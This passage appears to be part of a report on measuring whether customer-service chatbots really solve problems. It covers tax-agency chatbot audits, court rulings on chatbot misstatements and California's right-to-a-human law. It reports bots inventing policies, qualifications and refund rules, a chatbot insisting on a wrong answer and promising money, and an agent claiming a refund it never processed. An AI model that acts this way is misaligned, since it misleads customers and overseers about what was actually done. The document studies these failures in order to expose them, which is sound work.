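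Company ratings and customer surveys also cover different people. A customer who has stopped using chatbots no longer rates them but can still answer a survey. A bot's rating can therefore rise even if the bot doesn't change. For example, if 700 customers have simple needs and are satisfied 90% of the time, and 300 have difficult needs and are satisfied 40% of the time, overall satisfaction in the first month is 75%. If every satisfied customer uses the bot again the next month but only 27% of the dissatisfied ones do, as Gartner's figure would suggest, satisfaction rises to 80%, because most of those who leave have difficult needs.

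Surveys about AI service in general mix good bots with bad ones. Respondents may be thinking of a phone menu from years ago or a scripted bot that a government office still uses. They can also be wrong about whether they dealt with software, since few companies label every message as Octopus does. Bad experiences are probably easier to remember than a two-minute chat that changed a delivery address. Asking about the latest contact, as Qualtrics did in its second survey, reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

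A later survey has an advantage over a rating given at the end of a chat because, by the time of the survey, the customer with the double charge may have seen her card statement and would no longer give the agent a 5.

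## Public audits of service bots

Auditors can test a bot with questions whose answers they already know, and they can check how its operator counts success. In Canada, auditors found that the tax agency's scripted chatbot answered two of six questions correctly, while publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. In the United States, an inspector general found that the tax agency counted some referrals as resolutions, left out people who gave up waiting, and didn't collect the feedback that one of its chatbots asked for. These audits show that an agency can report flattering figures for a service that often fails. The auditors didn't examine tone, so their findings don't show whether it played any part.

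### Six questions for a tax chatbot

Auditors can test a bot by choosing questions and writing down the correct answers in advance, asking the questions as an ordinary user would, and comparing the bot's replies with those answers. This catches mistakes that customers wouldn't notice and so wouldn't mention in a rating.

Canada's Auditor General used this method on Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's scripted chatbot, in *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Auditors asked Charlie six questions, two each about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes, and it answered two correctly. Other AI tools on the web answered five correctly. Charlie's answers also tended to be brief, with little context.

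Six questions are too few to estimate a bot's accuracy. Even if they were a random sample of what taxpayers ask, the 95% interval around Charlie's score would run from 4% to 78%. The agency's accuracy threshold for Charlie was 70%, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). A bot that answers 70% of questions correctly would get two or fewer out of six about 7% of the time, so the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that Charlie fell short of the threshold.

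The choice of questions may also have put Charlie at a disadvantage. Two of the six were about business taxes, but Auditor General Karen Hogan told a parliamentary committee that the agency had given the bot only general personal tax information, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's notes on the meeting. Still, a shop owner with a business question would probably have gotten no better answers than the auditors did.

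Governments can run much larger tests. The Canadian Digital Service (2025) had experts check 800 questions from a trial of another bot, AI Answers, which covers federal services in general. They judged 95% of the English answers and 94% of the French ones accurate. The approximate margin of error for such a test is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For 95% of 800, it is 1.5 percentage points. The questions came from the trial itself, so they should resemble what people ask better than six questions chosen by auditors. But the Canadian Digital Service was evaluating its own product with the help of other departments, whereas the Auditor General is independent of the tax agency.

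The tax agency now offers a generative chatbot. iPhone in Canada reports that the chatbot was about 90% accurate in tests before its release, but its accuracy in real use was still unconfirmed in December 2025.

### How much depends on the questions

The auditors tested the agency's employees more thoroughly. Between February and May 2025, they made 167 calls to ask general tax questions. They also reviewed 153 recordings of real calls. The table shows the percentage of accurate responses.

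| Subject | Auditors' calls, general questions | Real calls, general questions | Real calls about the caller's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

On general questions, employees did 26 to 33 points better with real callers than with auditors. The auditors may have chosen harder questions than callers usually ask. There are too few recordings to tell, because only about a fifth of calls are general, which leaves roughly ten for each subject. But the same workforce's scores ranged from 17% to 98%, so an accuracy figure for a bot means little unless we know what people asked it.

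The Canada Revenue Agency had reported accuracy and call quality of over 87% since 2019. In a briefing responding to the audit, the agency said employees were 94% accurate on calls about taxpayers' own accounts, and that the Auditor General had confirmed this. The auditors found similar figures for individual taxes and benefits, but only 71% for business taxes. The same briefing also gave 94% as the result of all 130,000 of the agency's call reviews, which included general questions.

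About 80% of calls concern the caller's own account, so the 17% doesn't describe the whole service either. If the same split applies to calls about individual taxes, employees answer about 84% of them accurately, judging by the recordings (0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 50%).

The agency's reviewers were also lenient. When the auditors rechecked 51 of the reviews, they disagreed with the reviewers most about business tax calls. The reviewers had rated all of these accurate and complete, but the auditors found 90% accurate and only 50% complete. One reviewer passed a call after checking a single answer, although the employee's other answers were wrong. A company that uses an LLM to grade its chats could check the grades the same way, by having someone who knows the rules regrade a sample.

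### Satisfaction, manners and accuracy

The agency also reported that 77% of callers were satisfied. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, this figure came from surveys that covered less than 2% of answered calls and excluded everyone who never reached an employee. Over roughly the same period, annual complaints about the call centers rose 145%, from 1,673 to 4,104, though this is still very few compared with 10 million answered calls.

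Most of the callers in the survey probably asked about their own accounts, where the answers were usually right, so comparing the 77% with the 17% does not show that callers were happy with wrong answers.

The auditors didn't report whether Charlie or the employees were friendly. The closest thing in their report was the scorecard the agency uses to evaluate employees.

| Part of the evaluation | Weight |
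|---|---|
| Call length and keeping to schedule | 45% |
| Confirming the caller's identity | 11.25% |
| Communication | 11.25% |
| Behavior | 10% |
| Accurate and complete answers | 9% |
| Actions, processes, policy and procedure | 13.5% |

Communication and behavior together count for more than twice as much as accurate and complete answers. An employee who gave only wrong answers but did everything else perfectly could still score 91%. The audit doesn't define communication or behavior, so these scores may reflect clear explanations as well as good manners.

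The agency accepted the recommendations and promised to finish revising its evaluation criteria by September 2026 to put more emphasis on accuracy and completeness. None of the recommendations dealt specifically with Charlie. When a member of Parliament asked whether the agency should drop or improve the bot, Hogan called it "a management decision", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

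### Counting use as success

The Canada Revenue Agency's public figures for its generative chatbot measure how much people use it. The agency told Parliament that the bot had answered over 1.5 million questions in 1.1 million sessions between April and August 2025. It added that these sessions "eliminate phone calls that might have otherwise occurred", but gave no comparison to support this claim.

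The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that 445,000 sessions between late February and the end of April allowed users "to find their own answers" to more than 657,000 questions. That count treats every question as a success. A taxpayer who rephrases a question twice because the bot misunderstood it adds three questions to the total, even if all three answers are useless.

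In 2024–25 the agency sent 8.6 million phone calls, more than a quarter of the total, to its automated phone service without giving callers the option of speaking to an employee.

The CFPB's 2023 report on bank chatbots drew on complaints from US customers who had similar trouble getting past the bot to reach a person. Complaints are good evidence of how a service fails, and they can alert a regulator to problems that a test with known questions would miss, such as a chat that never offers an employee. But they can't show how often those failures happen, because nobody knows how many other customers had the same trouble and didn't complain.

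### Menus and typed questions at the IRS

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) covers a chatbot for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. Like Charlie, this bot gives prewritten replies and doesn't use generative AI. Users can choose from menus, and in the English version they can also type into a search box.

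In March 2025, TIGTA followed 206 paths through the menus and found 29 responses (14%) that needed improvement. Some contained a broken link, and one offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors also typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of them (83%), the bot either failed to recognize the term or gave an insufficient response. Typing "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced programming code.

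The auditors didn't report how many people use each route, so these results don't give an overall failure rate. If the auditors' rates apply, the bot falls short 21% of the time when one user in ten types a question and 49% of the time when half do. An operator could estimate the overall rate better by taking the test questions from its own chat logs.

Unlike a wrong answer, a broken link is visible to the taxpayer, who can then look elsewhere. Most of TIGTA's examples are visible failures like this, so they are less likely than a false promise to leave someone satisfied with an unsolved problem. TIGTA didn't assess the bot's tone or compare it with a friendlier version.

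The IRS told TIGTA that it had since corrected the broken links and inadequate responses and had asked its vendor to add a search box in Spanish.

### Referrals, disconnections and abandoned chats

Taxpayers who need more help can go from the chatbot to a live chat with an employee. When the chat ends, the employee records one of three results. "Resolved or deflected" means the employee answered the question or referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS. "Disconnected" means someone left or lost the connection. "Referred to ACS" means the employee told the taxpayer to phone the collection department, which runs the chat.

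The IRS therefore counts a chat as resolved if the employee sends the taxpayer to another department, but not if the employee sends them to the collection phone line, although the outcomes are similar. The IRS also leaves out people who give up before an employee joins, whereas TIGTA included them in its totals for February 2023 to December 2024.

| Outcome | Chats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved or referred to another department | 290,181 | 46% |
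| Referred to the collection phone line | 81,377 | 13% |
| Disconnected | 127,288 | 20% |
| Left before an employee joined | 136,838 | 22% |

On this count, 54% of chats were unresolved. Excluding people who left early, as the IRS prefers, raises the resolved share from 46% to 58%. It is impossible to tell from either figure how many of the "resolved" taxpayers had only received a referral. The resolved share could also be too low, because some people who disconnected may already have had their answer.

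These results are for employees, not the chatbot. Everyone in the table had already used the bot, and anyone it helped would have had no reason to continue to a live chat.

TIGTA warns that the underlying data are unreliable. The IRS's reports contained 22,628 more result codes than live chats, because employees sometimes chose several codes or none. One report listed an employee as handling 603 chats at once, although the software allows only three. IRS managers knew that the totals didn't match but hadn't investigated why.

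IRS officials credited automated chatbots with reducing demand for phone help, and in June 2025 the agency made its live chat program permanent. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the IRS couldn't substantiate such claims because it had never analyzed how well the chats worked. The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. In a reply quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, IRS official Lia Colbert acknowledged the findings but wrote that the program "now serves millions of taxpayers annually", which measures use rather than effectiveness.

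### Feedback that nobody read

When an IRS chatbot session ends without a transfer to an employee, the bot asks two questions about whether the information was helpful. It then thanks the user and says the IRS is collecting the feedback to improve its service. IRS officials told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

The IRS gave a different account to the National Taxpayer Advocate, who leads an independent office within the agency. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #3* records a recommendation that the IRS measure whether its chatbots and voicebots resolve taxpayers' problems. The IRS replied that it already surveys users about whether they were satisfied, found the bot easy to use and got help with their issue, and that the survey includes space for comments.

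Both accounts could be accurate if they refer to different bots, since TIGTA examined only the collection department's. But even a survey that works as the IRS describes would record only whether taxpayers thought the bot had helped, and the survey TIGTA examined excludes everyone who went on to an employee.

The Advocate replied that measuring only satisfaction makes the data less useful, and asked for a measure of service quality. The recommendation is now closed as "partially adopted". The IRS agreed to TIGTA's separate recommendation to set standards for the collection department's chats, but so far it has promised only to evaluate possible measures.

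### Answered calls and resolved problems

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration didn't test the IRS's voicebots, which answer common questions by phone and let some callers set up payment plans. The IRS's best-known phone statistic, "level of service," also excludes them. It is roughly the share of callers seeking an employee who reach one. The IRS reported 87% for its main lines in the 2025 filing season, but employees answered only 32% of all calls, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress*. The 87% figure leaves out calls to other departments and calls that went to automated systems.

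An unhelpful voicebot can raise an agency's level of service. Suppose 50 callers want an employee and 40 reach one, so the level of service is 80%. The agency then sends 20 of the 50 to a voicebot, and employees answer 27 of the other 30. The level of service rises to 90%, even if the voicebot helps none of its callers.

The IRS has started to replace this measure. It planned to introduce a broader one, the customer response rate, by October 2026:

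customer response rate = (calls and live chats answered + paper cases closed) / (calls and live chats received + paper cases received).

The IRS describes the result as the percentage of taxpayer inquiries "resolved". The formula counts every answered call as a resolved inquiry, whatever the employee says. The Taxpayer Advocate Service responded that the measure must also reflect whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved.

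TIGTA auditors listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS phone lines, and Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service* reports that about one caller in four did not receive quality service. The new formula would count all calls like these as resolved because an employee answered them.

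## Legal disputes over what chatbots told customers

A customer who relies on a false promise from a company's chatbot can sometimes make the company pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, and in 2026 a German court ruled against a beauty company whose bot had exaggerated its doctors' qualifications. But a Chinese court rejected a user's claim to money that a general-purpose chatbot had promised. The Air Canada case shows that a failure can go unnoticed for months when the customer likes the answer. None of these rulings depended on how friendly the bot was, and they can't show how often bots mislead customers.

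### A bereavement fare at Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that passengers who "have already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they completed a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

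The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt didn't read that page, according to *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*, an account of the case by the Canadian law firm Lerners.

Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, C$845.38 for the flight home. An employee had said by phone that the discounted fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17 and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February. After Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the bot's link to the correct policy. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept, and never paid the refund.

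### Three months before the mistake came out

The chatbot had named a form and a deadline, so Moffatt had no reason to keep asking about the rule. In a survey at the end of the chat, he would presumably have said that he was satisfied and that his question was resolved.

Tracking repeat contacts wouldn't have exposed the mistake quickly either. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the chat, but learned only the size of the discount. The refund application arrived six days after the chat, within the seven-day window that some companies use to count repeat contacts, but in the airline's records it would have looked like a customer following instructions. The airline admitted the mistake 89 days after the chat.

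Apart from the word "kindly", the quoted answer was businesslike. Neither side argued about the bot's tone, and the tribunal didn't consider it. Moffatt believed the answer because it came from the airline and sounded like a policy. A model trained to be warm may be too ready to tell customers what they hope to hear, but this bot apparently predated generative AI.

A false answer can be discovered much faster when customers dislike it. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that the program logged them out when they switched computers. One of them emailed customer support, and a bot replied that this was expected under a policy limiting each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. Users complained publicly, and some said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, apologized, explained that an AI support bot had given the wrong answer,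 and said the company would label AI replies to support emails.

No court ruled on the Cursor incident. Both bots misstated a policy, but Cursor's users had an immediate reason to object, while Moffatt had been told something welcome and learned it was wrong only when the refund didn't come. A company that waits for complaints will therefore tend to hear about false refusals sooner than false promises.

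### How the tribunal reached its decision

The Civil Resolution Tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal theory, so tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which someone carelessly makes a false statement and another person loses money by relying on it. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five elements.

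| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was providing a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy page |
| The airline was negligent | It hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer can't know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't |
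| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers thought this amounted to treating the bot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's, although news reports often attribute the idea directly to the airline. Rivers decided that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

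The link to the correct policy didn't help the airline, because Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust the policy page more than the chatbot, or check one part of the website against another. The airline also said that its contract terms protected it, but didn't give the tribunal the relevant ones. The case therefore doesn't show whether well-written terms would have protected the airline.

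Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88, because the decision contains two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favor.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, in Canada or elsewhere. In an email to other academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it a modest extension of earlier law, which already held people liable for tools they had programmed in advance. That makes the outcome less surprising than the publicity suggested.

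### A German ruling on invented qualifications

The two managing directors of Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments, work there as doctors and appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked in April 2025 whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the company's website chatbot answered yes, although neither had completed specialist training. In two further answers, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist. All three answers ended with an offer to book an appointment.

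The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW demanded that the company promise not to repeat the claims. The company switched the bot off, then instructed it to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter to block the word. It admitted the mistake but wouldn't sign the promise or pay the association's costs of €260. The association sued, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm upheld its claim in full. The association published the judgment on its website.

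The company argued that the bot generated its answers autonomously and that nobody could tell what had caused the false ones. It said that a contractor had built the bot using only the company's own texts, and that those texts were correct. It also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles before deciding.

The court regarded the bot as a tool that the company used to talk to potential patients. It reasoned that the company had enough control over the bot to be responsible, since it had easily stopped the false answers once the association complained. The judges compared the bot to a website that assembles contracts from users' answers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2021 that such a website's output counts as its operator's conduct, even though no person approves each document.

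This reasoning would also apply to a bot that invents a refund rule. But the ruling may change, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026.

### A Chinese ruling on a chatbot's promise

In June 2025 a man in China asked an AI chatbot about a university for a sibling's application, and it gave the wrong location for the main campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right. It promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*). He did, claiming 9,999 yuan from the developer.

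The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. It ruled that an AI system can't make a legally binding promise of its own. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, the court added that the developer hadn't authorized the system to make promises on the company's behalf.

The user also couldn't show that he had reasonably relied on the promise or suffered actual harm. The court considered that the developer had displayed warnings about AI-generated content on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers, explains that the court also considered the kind of service involved. A general-purpose chatbot receives unpredictable questions on every subject, and the court didn't think its developer could check all the answers.

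That argument is much weaker for a shop's service bot, because the shop chooses which subjects the bot covers, knows its own refund policy and can test the bot on it. In *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, an article from the law firm Gowling WLG, Liang expects Chinese courts to demand more of companies that have more control over a system and profit more from it. The ruling is therefore poor evidence that a retailer in China could ignore its own bot's promises.

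### Legal claims over a bot's mistake

The same false answer can lead to different legal claims that don't all require the same proof. Negligent misrepresentation covers what a customer lost by believing the answer. In the double-charge example, the shop owes the customer $60 whether or not its agent said anything. The agent's false statement that it had sent the refund adds to her claim only if believing it caused her a further loss. She might have paid an overdraft fee or missed the deadline for disputing the charge with her card company. Such losses become more likely the longer she believes the agent.

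Contract law can entitle a customer to what the bot promised, even if she lost nothing by believing it. In the United States, the federal E-Sign Act allows software to form a contract if its actions are legally attributable to the company. One way to establish this is through apparent authority, which applies when a company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to think that an agent can act for it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, argues that a service chatbot can meet this test because it has the company's branding, an official role and a reassuring tone.

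If courts accepted that argument, a chatbot's reassuring manner could matter legally, since it might make a customer's trust more reasonable. None of the three rulings relied on the argument.

In common-law countries such as the United States and Canada, a promise usually becomes a contract only if the customer gives something in return. A chatbot's offer of $100 in credit may not bind the company if it was purely a gesture, but it may if the customer had to drop her complaint to get the credit.

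The company can also generally withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy a vehicle because the price was too good. Whether a seller could enforce such an offer would depend partly on whether they accepted it in time.

Rules against unfair or deceptive practices can be enforced even if no individual customer has suffered a loss. The German law used against Aesthetify bans misleading statements that could lead consumers to decisions they wouldn't otherwise make. An association or regulator can therefore act before anyone has complained. But the remedy may do little for customers who have already lost money. The court in Hamm threatened the company with fines of up to €250,000 for each new violation, but apart from the costs of the lawsuit, the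 only payment it ordered immediately was €260 to the association.

No American court appears to have decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The law firm expects courts to treat a chatbot's statements much like any other text on a company's website. However, it notes that neither the Canadian nor the German decision came from a high-level court.

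### Which defenses have worked

The companies in the three cases used overlapping defenses, with different results.

| Defense | Air Canada | Aesthetify | Chinese AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company isn't responsible for what the bot said | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Correct information was available on the website | Rejected | Rejected | Not a main defense |
| Users know, or the company warned them, that AI can be wrong | Not discussed | Rejected | Accepted |

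California has restricted the defense in the top row. DLA Piper explains that a 2025 law, AB 316, stops companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the customer was partly to blame. A company in Air Canada's position could therefore point out that the customer ignored a link to the correct policy.

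A general warning that AI makes mistakes is also a weak defense for a company with a service bot. The company invites customers to ask the bot instead of an employee, and few would do so if they had to verify every answer. A narrower warning, such as a notice that an employee must approve any refund over $200, might do better because the customer then knows which promise not to rely on yet.

Companies have a stronger defense when the mistake is obvious. Buyers generally can't hold a seller to a price they know is an error, such as $1 for a new car. Many service mistakes are harder to recognize. A 90-day period for claiming a discount sounds reasonable. PYMNTS, a payments news site, observes in *Courts to Companies* (2026) that an invented policy looks real when it comes through a company's own support channel. Customers also can't see an agent's internal limits, so the traveler in Ng and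 colleagues' simulation couldn't have known that a $300 offer was too high.

### The right to reach a person

Some lawmakers have focused on how customers reach a person instead of a bot. California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual nationwide revenue. When a customer in California asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day.

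The law also requires a good-faith effort to keep later holds to 15 minutes each and total waiting time to an hour. Companies may not present a bot as human, and must disclose that it is a bot if customers could reasonably be misled. They have to provide a person only during business hours, and the 15-minute limit doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. Hospitals and credit bureaus are largely exempt.

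California legislators weakened the bill before it became law. The table compares an early draft with the final version, based on the texts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026).

| | Early draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Obligation | Provide human support | Make a good-faith effort |
| Complaints process for customers who can't reach a person | Required | Not required |
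| Maximum penalty | $10,000, for a pattern of violations | $5,000 for the first violation, $10,000 for each later one |

The bill's sponsor, Rick Chavez Zbur, said lobbyists had at one point asked for a one-hour limit, according to GovTech, a news site about government technology. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute version too rigid.

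A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce also objected to the principle, arguing that companies don't want dissatisfied customers and so have no reason to keep people waiting (CalChamber, 2026). This argument is less convincing because companies don't reliably know which customers are dissatisfied.

CalChamber also asked how the state would measure a good-faith effort. Under the final law, a company complies if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to meet the requirements. The law doesn't specify how many customers must reach someone in time. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, so a customer who can't get past a bot can't sue under it.

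AB 1609 will mainly help customers who know they have a problem, because the obligation begins when the customer asks for a person. Someone who believes a false promise won't ask, and neither will someone who feels rude interrupting a pleasant bot. The law also doesn't require the employee to solve anything, so a company could connect every caller within 14 minutes and leave all of their problems unsolved.

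A related California law, AB 578, deals more directly with resolving customers' problems but covers only food delivery. Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* explains that under the law, automation can't be the customer's only option in a dispute over money or service.

If the new rules lead more customers to use their right to speak to a person, companies' containment figures will fall even if their bots solve as many problems as before. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the handover into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes.

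### Why rulings can't show how common failures are

A legal dispute can establish facts that a rating or a transcript can't. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal had the chatbot's words, the actual policy, the ticket prices and the airline's admission, so it could determine that the answer was wrong and how much money the passenger lost because of it. That amount doesn't include the months of emails or the time the airline's staff spent defending the claim.

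The tribunal didn't establish how many other passengers had received the same answer. There may have been many, especially if the bot was scripted. Some may have got a refund after complaining, and others may have given up or never applied.

Few chatbot errors lead to a court ruling. Suppose a company's bot makes 1,000 false promises in a year, and half of the customers never notice, so they don't sue. Of the 500 who notice, 250 complain, the company refuses 50 of them, and 2% of those refused, or one customer, goes to court. If the company refused all 250 complaints, five customers would sue, although the bot had made no more mistakes. The number of lawsuits therefore depends on how the company treats complaints as well as on how often its bot is wrong.

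## How to measure resolution and sentiment together

Ratings, bills, complaints and lawsuits all miss some unsolved problems. To find them, a company has to compare how each customer felt with what its records show about the same contact. If it also randomly assigns customers to a warm or a plain agent, it can see whether warmth raises ratings without solving more problems. An outside evaluator with access to the records could do the same. The hardest parts are deciding in advance what counts as resolved, waiting long enough to find out, and checking chats that nobody rated.

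The company needs one row of data for each contact. It should include the agent's version, the type of request, the outcome, the customer's rating, the sentiment of the customer's messages and any later contact about the same problem.

### Defining resolution for each type of request

Before collecting any data, the company should write down what evidence would prove that it had resolved each type of request.

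| Request | Evidence of resolution |
|---|---|
| Refund a duplicate charge | Payment records show that the right amount went back to the right card |
| Change a delivery address | The carrier delivered the parcel to the new address |
| Cancel a subscription | No charge appears on the next billing date |
| Explain a fee | The answer matches the policy in force that day |

Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, on Salesforce's engineering blog, describes the same failure as the double-charge example. An agent tells a satisfied customer that it has processed a refund, but it never called the refund tool and the invoice is still open. Banerjee recommends checking the final state of the records and confirming that the agent changed nothing it shouldn't have, such as another customer's account. This standard is stricter than Salesforce's billing rule, which relies on the conversation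 and the customer's feedback.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a sample test in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Software checks that the support ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed", while an LLM judge assesses empathy and clarity. The refund status is better evidence than the ticket status, because an agent that can edit tickets could mark its own ticket resolved.

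A simple yes or no would hide important differences, so the company should sort contacts into five outcomes.

| Outcome | Double-charge example | Counts as resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | The extra $60 is back on the card | Yes |
| Correctly refused | The customer bought two pairs, and the agent clearly explained why she can't have a refund | Yes, but reported separately |
| Wrongly granted | She bought two pairs, and the agent refunded one against the policy | No, and reported separately |
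| Unresolved | The refund never arrived, or the agent refused it wrongly or vaguely | No |
| Unknown | The records don't settle the matter | Left out, with the number reported |

Reporting correct refusals separately protects an agent whose accurate but unwelcome answers get low ratings. Wrongly granted requests also need their own row. Those customers got what they asked for, so counting them as satisfied but unresolved would exaggerate how often customers are fooled.

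When an employee finishes solving a customer's problem, the company should record both that the problem is solved and that the AI agent didn't solve it alone.

Results also need to be broken down by type of request. *Contact Complexity in Customer Service* (2024) describes a review of 400 transcripts, half from very complex contacts and half from very simple ones. Reviewers judged that 85% of the simple contacts ended with a solution, but only 26% of the complex ones. At those rates, a company whose contacts are half simple would resolve 56% of them, and one whose contacts are 80% simple would resolve 73%, even if their agents were equally good.

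### Following customers after the chat

Desmarais's definition of first-contact resolution requires counting repeat contacts through any channel, but a chatbot's own dashboard may count only people who return to the chat. Suppose an agent promises 100 customers refunds that never arrive. Thirty return to the chat, 25 phone, 10 dispute the charge with their bank, and 35 do nothing. The chat log shows 30 repeat contacts and a search of every channel finds 65, but only the payment records show all 100 failures.

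The company can match contacts across channels by account, order number, email address and phone number. It should start the follow-up period on the date by which the agent promised a result, since a customer has little reason to get in touch again before then.

The company should also question a random sample of customers several days after that date. If the agent promised the $60 within seven business days, two weeks after the chat would be reasonable. Three questions are enough:

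1. What did the agent tell you would happen?
2. Has it happened?
3. How satisfied are you with the service now?

The first question tests whether refusals were clear. A customer who still expects a refund that the agent refused hasn't understood the answer, however politely the agent gave it. Answers to the second question can reveal problems that aren't in the records, such as a parcel that the carrier marked as delivered but left at the wrong house.

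Researchers could ask a separate random group of customers, right after the chat, whether they think the refund has gone through. The answers would help show whether customers give high ratings after a failure because they wrongly believe they got the refund or because they liked the agent.

The later survey may prompt people to check their card statements and complain. To avoid counting those complaints, the company can calculate its repeat contact rate from customers who didn't receive the survey.

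### First-contact resolution and satisfaction

Many call centers track first-contact resolution as their main measure of success, partly because they believe it drives satisfaction. The best-known figures come from SQM Group, whose founder, Desmarais, reports that a 1% improvement in first-contact resolution goes with a 1% improvement in customer satisfaction. The net promoter score averages 55 among customers whose problem was solved in one call, 35 among those who needed more calls, and −27 among those who never got a solution.

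SQM has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells the surveys that produce them and says such a program returns 450% on its cost. It also gives awards to call centers with high scores, according to SQM Group's *Contact Center Customer Experience Studies*. The link between the two measures may be partly circular, since the same customers judge both, and someone who is pleased with a call may be more likely to say that it solved the problem.

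Academic studies show that resolution and satisfaction are related but give less reason to expect a one-to-one link. Feinberg, Kim and colleagues (2000), in *Operational determinants of caller satisfaction in the call center*, tested many of the figures call centers collect. Only two had a statistically significant influence on satisfaction: the share of calls closed on first contact and the share of callers who hung up while waiting. Both effects were weak. Oliveira and Joia (2011), in *Call Center Operational Performance Indicators and Customer Satisfaction*, also found a significant relationship in call centers serving a telecommunications company in Brazil.

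All of this research predates LLM agents or concerns ordinary call centers. Even if the two averages were strongly linked, a warm tone could still raise satisfaction without improving resolution.

Resolution rates also depend on who judges whether the problem was solved. Call centers average 70% when customers decide and 85% when the company does, according to Desmarais, who considers the customer's opinion more accurate. That makes sense when an answer is confusing, because the company might still count it as a success. But SQM surveys customers by phone within a day of the call, when a customer who was falsely promised a refund would still say that the agent had solved her problem.

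### Auditing chats that nobody rated

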